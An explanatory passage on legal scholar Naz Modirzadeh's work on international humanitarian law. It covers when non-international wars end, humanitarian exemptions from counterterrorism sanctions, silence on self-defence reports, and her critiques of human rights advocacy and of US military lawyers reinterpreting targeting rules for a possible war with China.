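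Non-international armed conflicts have even fewer rules. Under the main test that courts have endorsed, IHL applies until the parties reach a "peaceful settlement", which many armed groups and governments never do. Modirzadeh gave a historical reason for the gap in her interview with Harvard Law School's Bulletin. Lawyers had generally pictured such a war as a government fighting rebels on its own territory, but the United States and its allies now fight armed groups in other countries.

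The paper sets out four theories of when such a war ends. They give different results even for a single case, such as when a group has lost its territory and can mount only scattered attacks, but the army still hunts its members and nobody has signed a peace agreement.

| Theory | The war ends when | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way ratchet | The fighting is no longer intense enough, or the group no longer organised enough, to count as an armed conflict | Probably over |
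| No more combat measures | Military operations have generally closed and the armed forces have stopped acting with a view to combat | Continues |
| No reasonable risk of resumption | There is no reasonable risk that hostilities will resume | Depends on the forecast |
| State-of-war throwback | The parties reach a peaceful settlement | Continues |

The two-way ratchet would free prisoners soonest, but the law of war could repeatedly start and stop applying as fighting intensifies and subsides. Under the combat-measures theory, a state can prolong its own wartime powers by continuing to pursue its enemy. The risk theory depends on predictions that the state itself is likely to make, often from secret intelligence.

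In December 2016 the Obama administration held that the United States was still at war with al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both had the will and capacity to launch a strategic attack on the country. The administration thought such groups were very unlikely to surrender formally. Lewis and colleagues observe that this position holds under some of the theories but not others. They do not choose among the theories, in keeping with PILAC's rule against advocacy.

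The Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, supports their description of the gap. Its *Ending Wars* also calls the law "sparse at best". Modirzadeh is a non-resident senior fellow at the institute, so this support is not entirely independent.

### Aid and the Security Council

On April 1, 2019, Modirzadeh briefed the Security Council alongside Mark Lowcock, the UN's humanitarian chief, and Peter Maurer, president of the ICRC. Germany, which held the Council's presidency that month, had convened the meeting. She spoke about counterterrorism measures that get in the way of aid, a subject carried over from HPCR and the CHE Project.

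The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *8499th meeting* (2019) shows that Modirzadeh began by arguing that IHL and counterterrorism law serve different purposes, contrary to a common assumption. IHL accepts that some violence in war is lawful and protects aid to people on every side, while counterterrorism law aims to prevent and punish whatever it classes as terrorism, including support for it. If the purposes differ, lawyers cannot remove all the friction between the two with technical fixes, and states have to make a political choice between them.

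A 2017 pilot survey by PILAC provided better evidence than the anecdotes in her 2011 article. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents said that counterterrorism measures had curtailed their work. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much aid failed to arrive.

Four days before the briefing, the Council had adopted Resolution 2462 on terrorist financing, which requires counterterrorism measures to comply with IHL. Modirzadeh welcomed this but thought such general references too weak to resolve conflicts between counterterrorism law and IHL. She asked the Council to avoid vague definitions of support for terrorism, stop using humanitarian activities as grounds for sanctions, consider comprehensive exemptions for aid, and uphold existing protections. The request about sanctions addressed a practice PILAC had found in the al-Qaeda listings four years earlier.

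The Council adopted a broad exemption on December 9, 2022, in Resolution 2664. Fourteen members voted in favour and India abstained, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022). The resolution created a standing "carve-out" from the Council's asset freezes, which forbid people to make money or goods available to those on its sanctions lists. UN members must now permit the funds, goods and services needed for timely aid, or for other work that supports basic human needs, if they come from a type of provider the Council has specified. A bank no longer breaches the freeze by transferring an agency's money into territory controlled by a listed group. An agency that has to pay such a group a fee to reach civilians is probably protected too.

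This resembles what Modirzadeh had asked for, but it does not show that the resolution was her achievement. According to the Charity & Security Network, Hoey and Kirk, who worked on the draft, credited civil society organisations in general.

It is also narrower than the comprehensive exemptions she had wanted. Lewis and Modirzadeh called it a "watershed" in Lawfare's *The U.N. Security Council Adopts a Standing Humanitarian "Carve-Out"*, but explained that it does not cover travel bans or arms embargoes. An exemption from UN asset freezes also does not by itself change national criminal laws, such as those against material support, so the surgeon in the rebel-held town could still face prosecution.

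Radhika Kapoor, a fellow of the programme, wrote an interpretive note on the resolution with Lewis and Modirzadeh, which PILAC published in March 2023. They wrote it mainly for the officials who must implement the resolution. For each issue, they quote the text, identify the terms a government must interpret, and suggest points to consider. They had studied the negotiations and informally consulted government legal advisers. In their reading, the Council rejected a "zero-tolerance" approach and accepted that some benefit might reach listed groups when aid is delivered. They advise states to check their own laws against the resolution, because banks in practice follow their national regulators.

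The note ends with a section on the "opportunity to champion the humanitarian imperative", which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against advocacy, although Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh present the views as their own. The three went further in a guide for states, where they argue that counterterrorism aims increasingly prevail over humanitarian ones, partly because of confusion about how much the Council decides and how much it leaves to states. They consider it urgent to stop this trend.

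### Silence about self-defence

Modirzadeh's other briefing was about the law on the use of force. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. In recent years, more states have sent such reports after attacking armed groups on another state's territory without that state's consent. Most other governments do not respond. If their silence counts as agreement, the law of self-defence could change even though they never took a position.

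Modirzadeh, Blum and Lewis examined this in *Quantum of Silence* (2019). Lewis edited a catalogue of more than 400 apparent self-defence reports from 1945 through 2018. According to Harvard Law School, the paper argues for caution in giving silence legal weight and urges states to decide more deliberately when to speak. During the research, Modirzadeh briefed governments' legal advisers at a series of informal meetings in New York that Mexico and four other countries helped to host.

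On February 24, 2021, Mexico convened an informal meeting of Council members, open to all UN states, and Modirzadeh gave the opening briefing. She asked governments whether they were comfortable with a central rule of the Charter possibly changing without their input. Harvard counted 41 UN members that spoke. Mexico's official summary (de la Fuente, 2021, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico*) is probably the safer source because it lists the speakers by name, 33 besides Mexico.

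Most of those states said silence should not count as acquiescence, which supports the caution in PILAC's report. They disagreed on whether a state may attack an armed group abroad when the host government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. Several also complained that the reports are hard to find. In a 2025 position paper, Mexico repeated that silence is not acquiescence and blamed states' silence largely on the Council's opaque handling of the reports.

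## What has she argued in her own writing?

Modirzadeh's solo articles are more combative than PILAC's reports, and most criticise her own profession. She has criticised human rights researchers, lawyers who want to extend human rights law to war, and scholars of the war on terror. She often writes about what happens when lawyers blur the line between what the law requires and what they would like it to require. In 2025 she wrote about military lawyers who insist on that line, and she saw dangers in that too.

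### Human rights groups and Islamic law

In her writing, Modirzadeh first criticized the human rights movement, which she had just left. *Taking Islamic Law Seriously* starts from the premise that Islamic law, as many states apply it, violates international human rights law, and that most Muslims know this. She defines Islamic law as whatever people in a given place and time believe it to be, not what reformers think it could become. She argues that human rights professionals privately want human rights law to prevail but avoid the subject because they worry that saying so sounds like cultural imperialism.

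She read fifteen years of reports, letters and press releases from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Almost all of those that touched on Islamic law began with a disclaimer she calls *caveat fidelis*, in which the organisation declines to take any position on Islamic law itself. One of her epigraphs, from a 1992 Human Rights Watch report on Pakistan, reads like an example. Human Rights Watch blamed the Hudood laws, criminal laws based on Islamic law, for intensifying the oppression of women, but added that the issue was the state's use of religion "rather than religion itself". Above it she placed a quotation from a 2003 speech in which George W. Bush said the Middle East's troubles were "not the failures of a culture or a religion". Many people in the human rights movement were already uneasy about sounding like his administration.

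The disclaimer leaves these groups with little to say to a Muslim who believes that the law in question comes from God. Religious leaders, meanwhile, state plainly that this law should override human rights law. Modirzadeh thinks the groups' evasion harms local activists, Islamic law and human rights. She offers three alternatives but doesn't choose among them.

Reformist scholars would object that many of these laws are fallible human readings of sacred texts. She replies that the reformers have almost no influence in the states concerned. That may have been true in 2006, but an outside group that adopts her definition risks treating a government's version of Islamic law as the real one, which would make the reformers' work harder. Her diagnosis of the silence is stronger. By her account, Human Rights Watch first tried to state a position on religion and human rights in its 2005 *World Report*,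 after decades of work in Muslim countries.

### Human rights law on foreign battlefields

In *The Dark Sides of Convergence* (2010), Modirzadeh challenged a view popular among humanitarian-minded lawyers, that a state fighting abroad owes foreign civilians the protection of human rights law as well as international humanitarian law. The article won the Lieber Prize, which a group within the American Society of International Law awards for writing on the law of war.

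Governments usually resist this "convergence" of the two bodies of law because it would restrict their soldiers. Modirzadeh objected on behalf of civilians, and wrote that applying both was as bad for the Iraqi civilian as for the American soldier. She thought scholars had been very ingenious in finding ways to bring violations of IHL before human rights courts, but had thought much less about what human rights law would do on a battlefield.

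Suppose American soldiers at a checkpoint in Baghdad fire on a family's car. International humanitarian law requires them to take feasible precautions to avoid hitting civilians. Human rights law would add that they may kill only as a last resort and that the state must investigate. But the United States denies that its main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applies abroad, and no human rights court has jurisdiction over the United States. The soldiers would be subject to two standards, but nobody could enforce the family's rights under human rights law.

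The case for applying both human rights law and IHL is strongest where victims can sue in a human rights court, because IHL has no such court. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the deaths of six Iraqi civilians in Basra during the British occupation. It ruled that Britain's human rights obligations applied there and that Britain had failed to investigate five of the deaths properly. The families could not have obtained that judgment under IHL alone. The ruling came a year after her article and counts against its claim about Iraqi civilians in general, though less so for those who encountered American troops.

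### "Folk international law"

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Bush administration largely rejected international law as a limit on its war on terror, and many lawyers in the United States who worked on human rights and international humanitarian law fought this. Modirzadeh (2014) argued in *Folk International Law* that by 2013 many of them had accepted legal positions taken by the Obama administration that would have dismayed them in 2002. In her account, they had given up strict fidelity to the law for a chance to influence the government.

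She called the result "folk international law". It sounds like law and borrows from IHL, human rights law and the law on the use of force, but the government that uses it does not seem to be bound by it. In the debate that followed, her main example was the policy guidance President Obama signed in May 2013, which governed strikes on al-Qaeda in Yemen. It generally ruled out a strike if any civilian casualties could be expected, a much stricter standard than IHL's. But it was only policy, and she thought it drew critics into arguing about whether each strike met the standard and away from asking whether the United States could lawfully treat Yemen as part of a war.

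Her main opponent was Marty Lederman, a law professor, who exchanged posts with her and then replied at length in Just Security's *Folk tales*. They agreed that states should be free to hold themselves to higher standards than the law sets, and that the Presidential Policy Guidance did so. Lederman saw no harm in this. He argued that nobody would mistake a document with that title for law, and that even some confusion would be acceptable if it meant fewer civilian deaths.

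He quotes her as answering, "You lose something in the move". The move was to adopt a legal restraint without conceding that it was binding. She also wrote that the policy left respect for other states' sovereignty "almost entirely at the pleasure of the US President". Lederman called this a mistake, because the administration accepted that international law itself limited where it could use force, and Yemen had reportedly consented to the strikes.

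He also questioned her evidence. She had written that most allies thought American strikes outside Afghanistan broke clear rules, but she cited no ally that said so. He suggested that the human rights groups might never have thought the war with al-Qaeda unlawful, in which case they had given up nothing. These objections are serious because her account of a bargain depends on what the lawyers believed beforehand. But he conceded in Just Security that most allies and most lawyers reject the American view that the Covenant has no force abroad.

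Others were friendlier. Charles Kels, a military lawyer in the Air Force Reserve, largely sided with her in Lawfare's *Folk International Law and the Application of LOAC in Counterterrorism Operations*. He feared that picking rules from several bodies of law would deprive IHL of the clarity soldiers depend on. But he thought both sides had overlooked the armed forces' long-standing practice of following IHL in all operations, whatever their legal label. In *Modirzadeh on National Security Law as a Field*, Chesney (2014) discussed a footnote in which she described national security lawyers as a separate group with little attachment to the texts of IHL. He said her description of the field matched his own syllabus, but dated the field to long before 2001.

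### Passion in legal scholarship

*Cut These Words* (Modirzadeh, 2020) begins in the fourth hour of a conference on Syria at a military academy. The room was full of senior officers and leading scholars, some of them typing blog posts as they half-listened. No Syrians were present, nor were any of the junior soldiers who had carried out the orders under discussion. Modirzadeh had enjoyed the shared jargon and the closeness to power, but that day the pleasure "began to feel more like disgust".

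At dinner she sat beside a senior military man who had trained officers from Arab states in the coalition against the Islamic State. He told her he had been with Jordanian officers as they watched a video of the group burning a captured Jordanian airman alive. He'd had to tell them that they must still treat captured members of the group as Common Article 3 requires. He wept as he described it, and she felt she was having her first real conversation of the conference.

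Months later she was rereading a 2010 Justice Department memorandum on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen and alleged al-Qaeda operative in Yemen. She noticed a footnote citing the State Department's legal defence of the invasion of Cambodia during the Vietnam War, and realised that she knew nothing about the legal debate over that invasion. When she read it, she found scholars of the 1960s and 1970s arguing over questions that her own generation thought were new, such as when a state may attack an enemy based in a third country. Apart from that one footnote, lawyers debating the war on terror had almost entirely forgotten those scholars.

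She also enjoyed reading them, because she could sense a person behind the analysis. She found the most influential recent American scholarship "aridly technical", with little sense of context or history. The official texts had also grown longer. The Army's 1956 manual on the law of war was meant to fit in a uniform pocket, while the Defense Department's current one runs to more than 1,200 pages.

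Modirzadeh wants scholars to write with both rigour and feeling, and she thinks more than style is at stake. The Vietnam-era scholars wrote more about whether a state may intervene at all, while their successors write more about how it may fight, a shift she had criticised in 2014. But her own dinner story complicates the case for passion, because the Jordanian officers had every reason for rage and a dry rule that made no allowance for it protected the prisoners.

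In 2023 she wrote about Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school that views the field from the standpoint of formerly colonised states. Her paper's subtitle, "TWAIL's Unfulfilled Promise", signals her disappointment with it.

### Lawyers preparing for a war with China

In 2023 Modirzadeh also noticed that military lawyers she had long known were using a term new to her, "large-scale combat operations" (LSCO). It means a war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace against an enemy of similar strength, above all China. In *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, Modirzadeh (2025) argues that a group of American military lawyers is reinterpreting IHL for such a war, giving more weight to military necessity and less to the protection of civilians. She believes they are acting in good faith and found no attempt to weaken the bans on torture or sexual violence. They focus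 on the rules of targeting, which cover what an army may attack and how much care it must take.

For two decades the United States fought insurgents who had no air force, and its commanders often had time, good intelligence and a lawyer at hand. Planners expect commanders to have none of these advantages in a war with China. The enemy might cut communications and contest the air, so junior officers would have to make quick decisions alone. Military doctors have modelled 3,000 or more casualties a day and proposed treating the least badly wounded first, so that those troops can return to the fight.

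The founding text of this legal work is "The Eighteenth Gap" (2021), by Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden. An Army study had listed seventeen gaps in the Army's readiness for conventional war. Pede and Hayden added an eighteenth, between what the law of war requires and what soldiers and the public have come to think it requires. They blamed a counterterrorism "hangover", in which people mistake the cautious policies of the last wars for law. The table shows what this means for the three main targeting rules.

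| Rule | What it requires | What American practice added | What these lawyers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military objectives | Positive identification and central legal review of targets | Junior commanders decide on the spot, with less certainty |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage | Senior approval once expected civilian deaths pass a low number | Higher limits, with approval at the lowest possible level |
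| Precautions | Take all feasible steps to spare civilians | Warnings and close study of civilians' movements | Only what is feasible in a fast, intense battle |

The group accepts everything in the second column and treats it as the whole of the law. In Modirzadeh's phrase, the legal floor becomes the protective ceiling. In her reading, the reasoning on proportionality goes further and counts national survival as part of the military advantage. This risks mixing IHL with the law on the use of force, because a state that believed its survival was at stake could then accept far more civilian deaths.

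Her most telling evidence is a story that two generals and a military lawyer published in *Military Review* in 2025. The fictional Major Casey must decide whether to strike what look like apartment buildings but probably hide important enemy weapons. The strike might kill tens of civilians, or a hundred. He can't reach his lawyer, and the line to headquarters has been down for four hours. He concludes that the strike is lawful but still hesitates, partly because he remembers the criticism of American strikes on Afghan drug laboratories in 2019. The three writers want to train officers out of this hesitation. Modirzadeh points out that others might see the hesitation as the last chance for moral and legal reflection.

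She also describes a growing hostility to outside scrutiny. Military lawyers have long argued, with good support in the law, that the legality of an attack depends on what the commander knew at the time, not on how many people died. Some now go further and treat the results as irrelevant and anyone outside the operation as unfit to judge it. She contrasts this with the military's response to a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military admitted its mistake after a *New York Times* investigation. She expects fewer such admissions if the new approach prevails.

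Her evidence comes from military journals, doctrine, speeches and conversations with current and former military lawyers from the US and other countries. Some of it came out of an expert workshop that her own programme, PILAC, convened with West Point's Lieber Institute and the ICRC. The workshop's discussions led to the Lieber Institute's *Large-Scale Combat Operations Symposium*. Modirzadeh quotes a post from that series in which two contributors warn that lawyers will not be able to advise on every major strike.

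Senior officers clearly hold these ideas, but it is harder to tell how far they have spread. Pede urged military lawyers to "flood the zone" with their view of the law, but in 2022 one former military lawyer compared the result to "a light drizzle". Some senior officials told Modirzadeh that the group were overzealous outliers. However, government lawyers from Europe, Latin America and Africa had never heard of "LSCO" but recognised phrases such as "legal maneuver space" from talks with American colleagues.

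Her boldest claim is that the Biden administration refused to name a specific Israeli violation of IHL in Gaza partly because of this change in military legal thinking, as well as politics. She shows that some military lawyers saw the outcry over Gaza as a preview of what the United States would face in a larger war. That makes the link plausible, but it doesn't directly show that their view shaped what the State Department said.

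Military lawyers raised the objection she calls perhaps the most powerful, telling her in effect to calm down. They say they are only separating law from policy, and some reminded her that she had demanded the same thing in the Obama years. She replies that a modest-sounding return to basics can still change the law in practice, because the targeting rules depend so heavily on judgment and on what people expect of armies. This gives expectations more weight than she seemed to allow in 2014. But the newer article also supports her earlier warning to Lederman that something is lost when restraints rest on policy alone, since these lawyers can now propose to drop those restraints without proposing to break the law.

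She argues that the prospect of a war with China is already changing how the armed forces teach and apply the law, even though others told her such a war is unlikely. She also argues that small reinterpretations can alter IHL without any change to a treaty, in response to those who think it is too well established to shift. She does not say which reading of the law is correct, and people who saw her drafts disagreed about her purpose. Some welcomed the drafts as an overdue record of sensible legal work, some read them as a warning about mass civilian deaths, and some worried that naming the project would give it undue weight.

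A last objection is that the timing is wrong, because a Pentagon hostile to legal limits makes these lawyers look like defenders of the law. The article notes that in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff he would close the Pentagon offices that work to reduce civilian harm. Modirzadeh accepts that the lawyers may now serve leaders who share their complaints about IHL but would go further than the lawyers intended. She thinks this makes the debate more urgent.
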